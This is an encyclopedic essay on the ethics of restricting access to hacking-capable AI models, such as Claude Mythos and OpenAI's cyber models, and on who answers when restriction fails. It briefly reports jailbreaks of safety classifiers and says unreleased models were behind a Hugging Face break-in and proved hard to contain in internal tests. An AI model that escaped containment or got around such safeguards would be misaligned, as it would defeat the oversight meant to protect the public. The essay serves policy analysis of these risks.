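# The ethics of restricting access to dangerously capable AI models, and who answers when the restriction fails

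## What restricted release is and how it came into use

A restricted release gives an AI model to chosen recipients and withholds it, or its full abilities, from everyone else. Developers do this when they judge that a model could do serious damage in the wrong hands. The most fully documented case is Claude Mythos, a line of models from the US company Anthropic that are unusually good at breaking into computer systems. Anthropic announced the first, Claude Mythos Preview, on 7 April 2026 and gave it to roughly fifty organisations.

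The gatekeeper of such a model is whoever decides who may use it. So far that has mostly been the company that built the model, though the US government has begun to take part in these decisions. People disagree about whether a company should hold that power, whether anyone should, and who should answer for the damage when the wrong person gets access.

### One ability, two uses

A vulnerability is a mistake in a program that lets someone make the program do what its owner never intended. An exploit is a working method for taking advantage of a vulnerability. Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, describes how Mythos Preview finds vulnerabilities and writes exploits for them. A user gives the model a program and a short instruction. The model reads the code, identifies places where it might break, tests them, and writes a report with an exploit attached.

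A defender wants that report because the exploit proves that the flaw is real and can be run again after the repair to check that the hole has closed. An attacker can use the same report to break in. Two people can type identical requests, one to test her own company's server and the other to steal from it. The differences lie in who is asking, whether the system's owner agreed, and what happens next. An ability that serves both purposes is usually called dual-use, and Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) applies the term to cybersecurity as a whole.

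Claude Mythos Preview was much better at exploiting software flaws than Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, quotes a test by Anthropic on flaws in the Firefox browser. Opus 4.6 turned the flaws into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times. Anthropic had not trained Mythos Preview to do this. Mosk notes that the skill came from better reasoning about code and greater autonomy, so a developer probably cannot keep the coding skill and leave out the hacking skill.

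Access is an ethical question as well as a commercial one because both releasing a model widely and restricting it shift risk from some people to others, most of whom (patients, bank customers, anyone with a phone) have no say. If a developer releases the model to everyone, a hospital's security staff get it on the same day as the gang that wants to extort the hospital. Restricting it to a few users lets them repair their software first, but everyone else has to wait, including many people who would never have misused it.

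### Forms of release, from most control to least

A developer keeps the most control over a model by letting only its own staff use it, though outsiders can still benefit a little. Anthropic's staff used Mythos Preview for some weeks before announcing it, and reported flaws they found with it to the maintainers of the affected software. One was a 27-year-old bug in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash any machine running the system just by connecting to it.

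The next form is hosted access for chosen recipients. The model runs on computers that its provider controls, and recipients send it requests over a network, so the provider can log, limit or end their use. A tighter version gives customers the model's output but no direct access to the model. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains that, since August 2026, business customers have been able to run a Mythos scan on code they own. They get back a list of flaws and suggested patches, but they cannot prompt Mythos itself, so they cannot ask it for an exploit.

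A developer can also sell one model in two versions. Anthropic began doing this on 9 June 2026, when it released Claude Fable 5 to the general public and Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some safeguards lifted, to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. According to Anthropic, separate AI systems called classifiers check Fable users' requests. When a classifier detects a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or an apparent attempt to copy the model's abilities into a rival product, an older and weaker model answers instead and the user gets a notice. Anthropic set the classifiers cautiously, so they also catch some harmless requests, but they were triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions.

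The split depends on how well the classifiers work. In a bug bounty, outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, a trick that defeats the safeguards across the board. The UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief trial, and Anthropic concedes that preventing them completely is probably impossible. The public release also came oddly soon after Anthropic had judged that no existing safeguards were adequate. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) put the gap at less than three months, but on 2 June, a week before Fable 5 came out, Anthropic was still writing in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built the safeguards that general access would need. Anthropic may well have finished them in that week, but an outsider had no easy way to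 tell.

In a staged release, a developer publishes a weaker version of a model first and stronger versions later, and watches for misuse in between. The developer keeps control until the final stage. The least restrictive option is to release open weights, which means publishing the model's numerical parameters. Anyone with suitable computers can then run the model, retrain it to remove the safeguards, and pass on copies that nobody can recall.

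### From GPT-2 to structured access

The best-known early case is the staged release of GPT-2, a model that wrote plausible prose. OpenAI, the US company that later made ChatGPT, announced the model in February 2019 but published only a small version, because it feared that people would use the full one to produce disinformation and spam. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model that November.

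OpenAI kept its next model, GPT-3, on its own servers in 2020 and let approved users reach it through an interface. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) treats this as an early example of a broader approach, in which the developer controls how users interact with the system. The paper distinguishes use controls, which govern who may use the system and for what, from modification and reproduction controls, which stop users from altering or rebuilding the system to escape the use controls. A developer needs both, because a safeguard does little if users can remove it with further training.

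Shevlane's main argument concerns the difference between sharing a model as information and lending it as a tool, which lets people use it for certain purposes without having the model itself. Withholding selected pieces of information works badly for dual-use technology, because any information sufficient for the good uses is also sufficient for the bad ones. Microsoft researchers ran into this problem with a chatbot called DialoGPT. They worried about offensive output, so they published the model without the last piece of code it needed to produce text. Users who found substitute code online had a working chatbot, and the rest had one that could not produce text. The giver also cannot take information back, and the receiver can pass it on. A hosted service avoids much of this, since the developer can make users log in, watch for abuse, and withdraw an ability that turns out to be harmful.

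The company that hosts a model need not be the one that decides who can use it. Shevlane said that structured access does not have to concentrate power in technology companies, since developers could hand decisions about access to other bodies, or governments could regulate the developers.

### Project Glasswing

Anthropic made the decisions itself in April 2026, in discussion with US officials. *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven launch partners besides Anthropic. Three run large cloud services (Microsoft, Google and Amazon Web Services), three make chips or network equipment (NVIDIA, Cisco and Broadcom), and two sell security products (Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike). The other three are Apple, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, but did not name them.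 It said it did not plan to make the model, Mythos Preview, generally available.

Recipients could use the model to defend their own systems and open-source software, the publicly available code that much of the world's computing runs on. Anthropic expected them to search for vulnerabilities, test compiled programs without seeing the source code, secure the devices on their networks, and carry out penetration tests, which are attacks that a system's owner authorises to find its weak points. It committed up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security organisations. It also promised a public report within 90 days and suggested that an independent body might eventually be better placed to run the work.

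The purpose was to give chosen defenders access to a model before it, or its equal, became widely available. In June, Anthropic gave a rough length for this period, which might be called a defender-first window, when it predicted that many other AI companies would have models of this class within six to twelve months.

*Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, compared the launch with that of GPT-2 and found "elements of a publicity stunt" in both. The world had, after all, welcomed GPT-3 and adjusted to its successors. Willison, an independent software developer, agreed that calling a model too dangerous to release is a good way to create buzz, but thought the caution was justified this time. Maintainers of the Linux kernel and of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, were already saying that AI-written bug reports,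 until recently junk, had become legitimate. Willison also traced Anthropic's OpenBSD example to a patch dated 25 March and confirmed that the code was about 27 years old.

The comparison with GPT-2 is weaker than it looks, because the harm was a forecast in 2019, whereas in April 2026 anyone could inspect the few patches available. About 99% of the flaws were still unrepaired, and Anthropic had not yet reported how many it had validated.

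On 2 June Anthropic extended the project to about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries, in fields such as power, water, healthcare and communications. Each first had to meet Anthropic's security requirements. Anthropic estimated that, for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. The Financial Times reported that the recipients included NATO and ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026). Companies under Chinese or Russian control could not take part, because Anthropic's terms already barred them from all its models.

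### Where access stands now

The newest model in the line is Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic launched on 9 November 2026 alongside its public counterpart, Fable 5.2. US authorities temporarily blocked access to the earlier Mythos 5 in June, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Authorizes Limited Access to Anthropic's Mythos AI Model* (2026). Biomedical researchers apply for Mythos 5.2 through one programme and security teams through another, the Cyber Verification Program, which has had three tiers since 6 October. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out the terms.

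| Tier | Typical work | Who may apply | Approved users | Target time for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to incidents, analysing malware, confirming flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised penetration testing, writing exploits | Organisations | Up to 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | Up to 25 | None |

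Anthropic moved the Glasswing members into the Specialized tier, where it reviews every new application with the US government. It forbids some uses in all tiers, including extortion, election interference and denial-of-service attacks, and reserves the right to narrow or withdraw access "in our sole discretion" if it sees a breach of its policies. By default it keeps records of Mythos use for 30 days to look for abuse. On 30 November it opened Mythos 5.2 to verified US public-sector security teams through a government region of Amazon's cloud, according to Anthropic's *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden* (2026).

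"Restricted" now covers much more than it did in April. Independent researchers had no way to get access at launch, but they can now apply with a passport and a description of their work, and may hear back in two days.

OpenAI runs a similar scheme, Trusted Access for Cyber. The security newsletter AppSec Santa (2026) reported that on 30 April OpenAI limited its GPT-5.4-Cyber model to verified defenders. It also quoted a TechCrunch headline according to which OpenAI had earlier disparaged Anthropic for limiting Mythos. Mosk found that both companies offer less restricted versions of their models only to vetted security professionals.

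### Who might have to answer

Vetting can fail, and unauthorised people did use Mythos Preview in 2026. An access failure is any use of a restricted model by someone without permission, or by a recipient for a forbidden purpose. Suppose an employee of a testing firm lends a login to a friend, who uses the model to steal patient records from a clinic. The firm is the recipient. The developer built the model and approved the firm, and a government agency may have helped vet the firm. The servers were run by a vendor, which is a company that supplies the developer or the recipient with services such as hosting or contract staff. The friend is the outsider, and the misuse harms the clinic and its patients.

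Some organisations have more than one of these roles. Amazon Web Services was a Glasswing recipient and sold access to Mythos Preview through its cloud. Google did both and also builds competing models.

Here, a party is responsible for a harm if it failed in a duty to prevent the harm or can fairly be blamed for contributing to it. The friend and the employee are plainly responsible. The developer might be too, if its logs contained signs of a stranger's activity and nobody checked them.

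Accountability means having to explain one's conduct to someone entitled to judge it and impose consequences. A developer that publishes a frank account of the theft on its own website is accountable only if a regulator, a court or some other body could have demanded the account and acted on it. Liability is narrower still, because it covers only a legal duty to pay compensation or a penalty. Blame, accountability and liability often fall on different parties. The friend may be wholly to blame but live where no court can reach, while the firm owes the clinic money under a contract even though its managers did nothing wrong.

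## The case for the developer deciding who gets access

Anthropic and OpenAI each act as gatekeeper of their own most dangerous models, and each has published reasons for doing so. Neither company has set those reasons out as a single argument, but a defender of the practice could assemble a fairly strong one from their statements, adding only a premise from ordinary morality at the start:

1. Whoever creates a risk to other people must take reasonable care to limit it.
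2. The developer knows the model better than anyone else and can act at once on what it knows.
3. If defenders get the model before attackers have anything like it, they can repair their systems first.
4. No public body can yet do the job of choosing recipients competently.
5. So, for now, the developer should choose them.

### The duty of whoever creates the risk

The developer of a dangerous model has to take care that it doesn't hurt people, for the same reasons that a farmer who keeps a bull has to keep the fence mended. The neighbours did not ask for the bull, the farmer profits from it, and the farmer can mend the fence more easily than they can. How much care is reasonable depends on how severe and how likely the injury is, and on how burdensome the precaution is. By that measure, the developer of a model that writes working attacks on web browsers owes a good deal of care, and publishing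 the model with a warning would not be enough.

The developer also has to make the first decision about access, because it holds the only copy of the model when training ends. It can sell the model, lock it away or give it to a government.

A developer's duty to avoid careless release does not by itself give it the authority to decide who gets access. Withholding access is not always the careful choice, either. A clinic denied access still has to face attackers using whatever tools they find elsewhere, and the developer owes some care to that clinic too.

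### Knowledge and speed

Anthropic's staff learned what Claude Mythos Preview could do by testing it. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, call the model's skill at writing exploits one of the main reasons for its restricted release. They were most concerned that it could turn a flaw into an exploit primitive (a building block of an attack, such as the ability to overwrite protected memory) and then combine several into a complete attack. An agency that relied on published test scores might well have missed this.

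Hosted access lets the developer keep learning after release. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) describes classifiers that check the model's output as it appears. When they detect a likely violation in a high-risk case, the system can pause while a larger model reviews the conversation, and flagged activity can lead to a review of the whole account. Before the launch, OpenAI spent more than 700,000 hours of computing time on specialised chips searching for universal jailbreaks. A government that wanted to manage access itself would have to build similar safeguards or ask the developer to run them.

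The developer's knowledge has limits. OpenAI warns in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) that it may know less about who is using its model and why when customers reach it through another company's platform. Anthropic can measure how often Mythos Preview breaks into Firefox, but a national security agency is more likely to know which applicant has ties to a hostile state, and a water regulator is more likely to know which utilities run the oldest equipment. The developer's knowledge is a good reason to let it stop a release, but a weaker reason to let it choose the recipients.

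### The head start

Two months before Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) predicted that several providers would soon offer models with strong hacking skills, some with open weights. It said OpenAI wanted defenders to have its best models first. Anthropic's reasoning in April was much the same. Both companies assumed only that there would be a gap before such skills spread, and that defenders could use it. A repair to widely used software protects everyone who installs the update, so a few well-chosen recipients can help millions of people who never use the model. This argument does not establish how much the gap has helped in practice.

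Anthropic and OpenAI at first disagreed about how to choose who gets access, and Anthropic picked organisations. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) reported that OpenAI put less weight on restricting what models can do and more on verifying who uses them. OpenAI said it did not think it "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves", and promised objective criteria, identity checks and, over time, automated decisions.

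Despite sounding opposed to gatekeeping, OpenAI still writes the criteria, runs the checks and decides what each level of trust unlocks, as its limits on GPT-5.4-Cyber showed. The difference is whether a developer picks the users itself or sets rules for who qualifies. I think rules are better for a refused applicant, who can at least argue that they meet them. Anthropic's three-tier programme has since moved in the same direction.

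### What vulnerability disclosure lends to the argument

Security researchers have long faced a smaller version of the same choice. Someone who finds a flaw in a program can publish it at once, which alerts both users and attackers, or tell its maker privately and wait. The usual compromise, coordinated disclosure, is to tell the maker first and set a deadline for going public. Tech Brew's *The Mythos black box opens* puts the customary deadline at 90 days and reports that Google and Microsoft clashed in 2015 when Google kept to that deadline and published a flaw.

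Anthropic follows this practice with the flaws that its models find, and it will shorten the wait for flaws reported from 1 January 2027. Its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* sets a target of sharing details after 30 days for critical or high-severity flaws and after 45 days for others, or when a patch comes out, if that is sooner. Anthropic allows a 14-day extension if the maker is making progress. If attackers are already using the flaw, the target falls to seven days. Anthropic generally waits another 30 days after a patch before publishing full technical details, so that users have time to install it.

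The comparison with vulnerability disclosure helps the developer's case in one respect. A private party who finds a security flaw has dangerous knowledge and no public mandate, yet most of the security field thinks it responsible for them to decide who hears about it first. A finder who published everything immediately, because they believed nobody had the right to choose, would look reckless.

The comparison with vulnerability disclosure is imperfect, though. The developer built the model it is restricting, while the finder of a flaw didn't create the flaw. The finder also has little choice about whom to tell, because the software's maker is the obvious party to fix it. Anthropic had to choose some fifty organisations from thousands with a reasonable claim to access. A patch can also close a flaw for good, while a model goes on finding new ones. Most importantly, disclosure comes with a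 deadline, which stops the finder and the maker from keeping the flaw secret for as long as it suits them. In April, Anthropic set no deadline for giving outsiders access to Mythos Preview.

In June the security firm VulnCheck counted ten findings that had passed Anthropic's 90-day limit without being made public, with 168 more due to reach it within a month. Anthropic does give outsiders one useful check. Its disclosure dashboard (Anthropic, 2026) lists a hash of each finding, which is a string of characters computed from the details that does not reveal them. When the details come out, anyone can recompute the hash to confirm they haven't been altered. By 2 November the dashboard had 7,349 entries, and Anthropic was publishing details of findings whose waiting period had ended. There is no equivalent record of why it accepted one Glasswing applicant and refused another.

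### Whether a public body could do it instead

Anthropic does not claim that it should always decide who gets access. It raised the idea of an independent body when it launched Glasswing. In June, Anthropic (2026) told governments in its *Advanced AI Framework* that "self-assessment is not enough" and that a mature group of independent evaluators did not yet exist. It would like a government agency to be able to do the evaluations eventually.

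The claim that no public body does the job was close to true in April but stopped being so in June. O'Brien (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* that President Trump signed an order that month creating a voluntary process for vetting advanced models for up to 30 days before release. The Commerce Department then effectively banned Anthropic's two newest models for a time by barring foreign nationals from using them. On 26 June, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 Sol to a small group of customers at the administration's request. O'Brien reports that the administration approved those customers, while OpenAI said in its announcement only that it had shared their participation with the government.

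By mid-July the White House was deciding which companies could have the latest models, according to two people quoted in a CNBC report, *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). A White House official told CNBC that the White House does not approve releases. OpenAI objected to making such control the long-term default, arguing that it keeps the best tools from users, businesses, security teams and partners abroad.

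In April, defenders of developer choice could argue that there was hardly anyone else to decide who gets access. They can still argue that the government decides badly, or that its process is too new to trust, but this is harder to establish.

### The unilateralist's curse

Several companies can build models of this kind, though the argument so far has treated "the developer" as one company. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) explains that if any one of several parties can take a step alone, the party most optimistic about it decides for everyone. This "unilateralist's curse" can arise without greed or recklessness. In the paper's model, every party cares only about the common good, but they make different mistakes about what will serve it.

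One of their examples is the design of the hydrogen bomb. Until the late 1970s perhaps four governments knew the design, and each had decided to keep it secret. A single dissenter was enough to end that secrecy. Staff at a US magazine, the *Progressive*, thought the secrecy was itself harmful, worked out the mechanism and published it.

The mathematics is short. Suppose that releasing a model would in fact do more harm than good, so that its true value, V*, is negative. Each of N developers estimates that value with a random error, independent of the others' errors, and releases if the estimate comes out positive. Let F(x) be the probability that an error is no larger than x. One developer then wrongly releases with probability

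p = 1 − F(−V*),

and the chance that at least one of them does so is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^N.

Suppose five developers each independently have a 10% chance of wrongly judging a model safe to release. The chance that all five hold back is 0.9^5, or about 59%, so the chance that at least one releases it is about 41%. If they had agreed to follow a majority vote, at least three would have to make the same mistake, and the chance of release would be under 1%.

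| Developers | Chance that at least one releases | Chance that a majority votes to release |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 27% | 2.8% |
| 5 | 41% | 0.9% |
| 9 | 61% | 0.1% |

These figures assume that the companies' errors are independent, which is generous given that they hire from the same universities and run many of the same tests. If all five trusted one flawed test and always went wrong together, the chance of a release would be 10% whether they acted separately or voted. Shared errors therefore weaken the curse, but they also make voting less effective as a remedy.

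The unilateralist's curse also applies when any single developer can block a release. If the release would do good, and five developers each have an independent 10% chance of wrongly objecting, they would block it 41% of the time. The model is therefore an argument against letting the most extreme opinion decide, whether that opinion is for or against release.

Bostrom and colleagues propose three remedies. The parties can pool their evidence and reasoning before anyone acts. If they cannot talk, each can demand a wider margin of safety. A sensible bidder at an auction does the same by bidding below their own estimate, because the winner has usually guessed too high. Or the parties can defer to a vote, a law or an institution while continuing to disagree, or in the paper's words, "comply in action, defy in thought". Biologists did something like this in 1974, when they paused research on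 recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different sources, until a conference in February 1975 could agree on guidelines.

Some readers think the unilateralist's curse is given too much weight. The essay *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* argues that people wrongly treat it as a general defect of collective action, when agents who understand their own fallibility can correct for it. Bostrom and colleagues accept that ideal reasoners could do this without communicating, but doubt that real people can do the calculation. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* is more hostile to the idea, and observes that people tend to cite the curse when they want to stop someone else from acting.

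Many lone dissenters in history turned out to be right. Bostrom and colleagues discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War although most colleagues with the same access would presumably have voted against it. They answer that the successes may be easier to remember than the failures, and that the unilateralist's curse could have done some good in the past by offsetting too much deference. I doubt the second reply helps an AI company much, because Ellsberg had strong personal reasons to keep quiet, whereas a company with a new model usually has strong commercial reasons to sell it.

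The unilateralist's curse therefore supports deferring to a shared judgement before release. A company follows this advice if it consults its rivals, outside evaluators and a public agency, and holds back when most of them object. The argument gives much less support to a company that restricts a model on its own authority and expects this to keep people safe, because even if one of the five developers never releases, the chance that at least one of the other four will is still 34%.

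Events in 2026 partly supported this. A month after Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview, Axios' *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders* (2026) reported that GPT-5.5 was nearly as good as Mythos at finding and exploiting flaws in testing. OpenAI limited the version with fewer guardrails to vetted defenders, so both companies showed restraint, but Anthropic had no way to make OpenAI do so.

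A shared judgement also depends on who is included. Polling only those able to release a model would leave out any company that could have built one but decided against it, which would bias the vote towards optimists. It would also leave out nearly everyone who could be hurt. Bostrom and colleagues raise both problems without resolving them.

### The developer profits from its own judgement

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the launch of Mythos Preview "clearly incredible marketing" (Shopifreaks, *Sam Altman accused Anthropic of fear-based marketing with Claude Mythos*, 2026). He compared Anthropic to someone who has built a bomb, is about to drop it on you, and says "we will sell you a bomb shelter for $100 million".

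The joke is slightly wrong about the money, since the $100 million was usage credits that Anthropic gave away. But the credits were for a trial period, after which Anthropic said it would charge recipients $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens (tokens are the small chunks of text that a model processes). CNBC noted that the organisations the two companies chose often included their major business customers. A developer therefore gains from a frightening announcement and can favour the customers it most wants to keep.

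Anthropic's defenders can point out that it gave up sales to everyone else, and that what the Linux and curl maintainers were seeing also supports its claim of danger. Willison, who was not among the recipients, called the wait a reasonable trade-off. Altman is not a neutral critic either, because he has a competing product to sell. Anthropic has also lowered its price, to $8 and $40 per million tokens for *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

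All this is decent evidence that the danger was real, but the developer still has a conflict of interest, which comes from its position and does not depend on bad motives. A judge who owns shares in one of the companies before the court should step aside even if everyone trusts the judge to be fair. Anthropic's framework would apply the same standard to the outside evaluators who review a developer's risk reports, requiring them to have no financial interest in that developer. A developer choosing who gets access to its own model could never meet that standard. The conflict is a reason to let someone else inspect the developer's choices, and perhaps overrule them, even if the developer still makes the initial decisions.

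### Why build it at all?

David Sacks, an investor who co-leads President Trump's council of technology advisers, blamed Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, for the government's alarm. According to Sacks, Amodei came to Washington in April and in effect announced that "he had created a cyber weapon called Mythos". The jibe contains a fair moral objection, that a company that knowingly builds something dangerous should not take credit for guarding it.

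Anthropic can reply that it did not set out to build a weapon, since the hacking skill came with better coding. That is true, but Anthropic also says that Mythos Preview continued a trend it had been warning about for some time, so it can't have been very surprised. OpenAI can't make this reply as easily about GPT-5.4-Cyber, which it deliberately trained to be better at security work and more willing to do it, though it did so for defenders.

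The companies' more serious reply is that somebody else would soon have built such a model, and might have been less careful. If so, had the companies stopped, defenders would have lost their head start and still faced the danger. But every company in the race can say the same about the others, and each helps to make it true by building quickly. Building may have been the better of two bad options, but the companies are still responsible for choosing it.

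I think this objection means the developer can't claim credit for restricting access, but it still has a duty to do so. Someone who starts a fire, even foolishly, has the first duty to call the fire brigade. We don't admire them for calling, and we wouldn't normally put them in charge of the investigation. Similarly, a developer that was wrong to build a model has a greater obligation to control it, but a weaker claim to decide how.

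### Good intentions do not bind the next developer

One company's promise doesn't bind its competitors, and it may not bind the company itself for long. In February 2026, before Mythos Preview appeared, Anthropic replaced the firm commitments in its safety policy with what it called "public goals that we will openly grade our progress towards", according to CP24's *Anthropic ditches its core safety promise* (2026). The old commitments may have been unworkable, but a hospital that had relied on them would have had no say in the change.

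Anthropic's answer is to ask for a law covering companies that train models above a set amount of computation and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. These companies would have to test for catastrophic risks, publish the results, bring in independent evaluators and certify each year that they had followed their own safety frameworks. One enforcement option is an agency that could fine a developer, forbid further releases or, in extreme cases, restrict access to a model already in use. A company that obeyed the rules could still be sued.

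This is a good answer to the charge of hypocrisy, but accepting it means giving up much of the original argument. If rivals need binding rules because their judgement may be poor or self-serving, so does Anthropic. The proposal would also leave the way recipients are chosen mostly unchanged. Developers would have to secure the access they give to trusted partners, but outsiders would have no procedure for challenging the choice of partners. Developers would have to publish a system card, the detailed account of a model's abilities and test results, when they release a model for general access. A model that went only to chosen recipients would appear in a broader risk report, due every six months.

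## The case for wide access

Binding rules of the kind Anthropic asks for would still leave a few people deciding who may use a dangerous model. Some critics object to anyone holding that power and want far more people to have access. They usually argue that restriction harms the defenders it shuts out, concentrates power in whoever keeps the model, and prevents outsiders from checking what the model does. Someone can believe one of these claims and reject the others, and the remedies differ. Letting in more defenders would address the first but leave the company deciding who gets access. A few dozen independent inspectors might be enough to address the third.

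"Wide access" can mean open weights or a hosted model that anyone may use, and many people who want the hosted model would be alarmed by open weights.

### The security professionals' appeal

The claim about defenders was argued most publicly in June 2026. On 12 June, the US ordered that foreign nationals be barred from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not readily sort its users by nationality, so it cut off everyone. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) traces the order to a warning Amazon gave the White House that same day about a jailbreak in Fable. Anthropic said it had reviewed a demonstration of the technique, and that it had turned up a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could find without a jailbreak.

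Two days later, 54 security professionals published an open letter asking Howard Lutnick, the Secretary of Commerce, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, to lift the order and commit to an open, scientific and transparent way of assessing AI risks. The signatories named in *Cyber Experts Urge US to Lift Ban on Anthropic’s Frontier AI Models* (Poireault, 2026) include Alex Stamos, Facebook's former chief security officer; Joe Levy, who runs the security company Sophos; and Sandra McLeod, Zoom's head of security. SC Media reported that the list later passed 100 names.

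They granted that Mythos-class models are good at finding flaws and turning them into exploits. But they argued that any assistant that helps people write secure code has to be able to spot insecure code, and that OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Anthropic's own older models and the Chinese model Kimi 2.7 could all do it. They concluded that taking the best tools away from defenders without a good reason, while adversaries were advancing quickly, was dangerous. Edgard Capdevielle, who runs the industrial security company Nozomi Networks, told SC Media that "while defenders are bound by policy, attackers are not."

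These arguments conflict somewhat, because defenders can switch to Kimi 2.7 and lose little if it is just as good, but if Mythos 5 is much better, attackers would gain from it too. The signatories can fairly answer that their comparison covered finding insecure code, the only thing the reported jailbreak had exposed. But the original reason for restricting the Mythos line was its skill at writing exploits, and the letter's list of substitutes is much less informative about that skill.

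Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on 30 June. The public regained access to a hosted model with guardrails, but only the recipients Anthropic had chosen regained access to Mythos 5. The appeal's signatories objected to a sudden and unexplained restriction by the government, and could still think that Anthropic's own limits on access were right.

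### Power for whoever keeps the model

The Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, has published the fullest argument about power since Mythos appeared. It argues that gated releases, export controls and heavy guardrails all shift decisions about AI to a few companies and US agencies, which may then use safety measures for other purposes. The government had recently clashed publicly with Anthropic over the military use of Claude, so some observers wondered whether the June order was partly a punishment. Foreign governments also learned that Washington could take away a tool they relied on.

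Anthropic's launch of Fable 5 is a smaller example. Users normally got a notice when a weaker model took over, but not when the system flagged possible distillation, which means training a smaller model on a larger one's answers. AI researchers objected, and on 11 June Anthropic apologised and made those switches visible too. The episode lasted two days and did little harm, but users had no say in the rule and no way to avoid it.

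*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) describes how the developer of a closed model alone decides what behaviour is acceptable for everyone who uses it. With open weights, a hospital in Kenya or a newspaper in Brazil can adapt the model to its own needs and run it without sending its data to anyone else. Several of the paper's 25 contributors worked for organisations that publish or promote open models, including Meta and Hugging Face, but the paper concedes that open models probably won't reduce the dominance of the few companies that supply chips and computing power.

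Wider hosted access does almost nothing about this problem. When Anthropic switched off its models in June, paying customers had no more access than people who had never had an account. Only open weights remove the company's ability to switch a model off, and most of the resulting freedom goes to people who can afford to run a very large model. The argument from power therefore supports open weights or limits on the gatekeeper, but gives little support to the middle course of letting more customers in.

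The Stimson Center also argues that restricting access draws money and attention away from repairing weak systems, noting that the Trump administration proposed cutting $700 million from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency for 2027. The proposed cut is worrying, but nobody has shown that restricting Mythos caused it, and a government can afford both to restrict access and to repair weak systems. The center accepts that a temporary restriction may have been right for Mythos, as the first model of its kind, but opposes making the arrangement permanent.

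### Checking the developer's claims

The third claim is that outsiders need access to a model to examine it. With the weights, researchers can study how the model works inside, auditors can test it without the developer's filters, and journalists can look for failings the developer missed. Kapoor and colleagues add that companies regularly retire hosted models, after which nobody can repeat earlier experiments on them. They also admit that weights are not enough for some questions. For instance, a researcher needs the training data to learn whether a model picked up a bias from it.

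The Mythos case lends some support to this complaint. In April the public had to take Anthropic's word for how often Mythos Preview broke into Firefox, because Willison and other outsiders could check a published patch but not the model. A regulator could address this without general release by requiring the developer to admit qualified inspectors and let them publish their findings. Advocates of openness reply that a large and varied group finds things that a few chosen experts overlook, especially when it includes people the technology has hurt. They are probably right about that, but general release would also give attackers access to the model.

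### Withheld from the public, used inside the company

When a developer withholds a model from the public, its own staff and chosen recipients can still use it, and the staff often have a less guarded version. Mills (2026) recalls that an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers that had stood for more than 150 years. Unreleased models were also behind the break-in at Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, according to the same Axios report, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, which is based on more than two dozen sources.

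According to those sources, many employees of the two companies no longer believe that their strongest internal models can be released safely. Some want to stop training new ones. Others want to keep the best models inside the companies permanently and sell outsiders products made with them, much as business customers can already get a Mythos scan but can't prompt Mythos. That would be the most extreme form of the concentration that critics fear. It might not be safe either. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," and the same sources say the models have been hard to contain in internal tests.

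Kwon and Casper (2026) explain in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* why internal use can carry distinct risks. Companies often give their researchers "helpful-only" models, which comply with any request. An internal model may also be able to change the company's code, start training runs and direct other AI systems, none of which a customer's chatbot can do. An employee could misuse it or give it careless instructions. Companies also use these models to build the next ones, so decisions hidden from outsiders affect the models that everyone later uses.

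The law mostly looks elsewhere. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), at the evaluator Apollo Research, found that governance of internal use appeared to be absent. By January 2026, Kwon and Casper could describe partial coverage:

| Law or proposal | Does it reach internal use? | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Probably, when a company puts a system into service for itself | Developers judge which changes are big enough to need a new assessment |
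| California's SB 53 | Yes | Key terms such as "extensively" have no definition, and nobody independent verifies the reports |
| New York's RAISE Act | Yes | The same, and no protection for whistleblowers |
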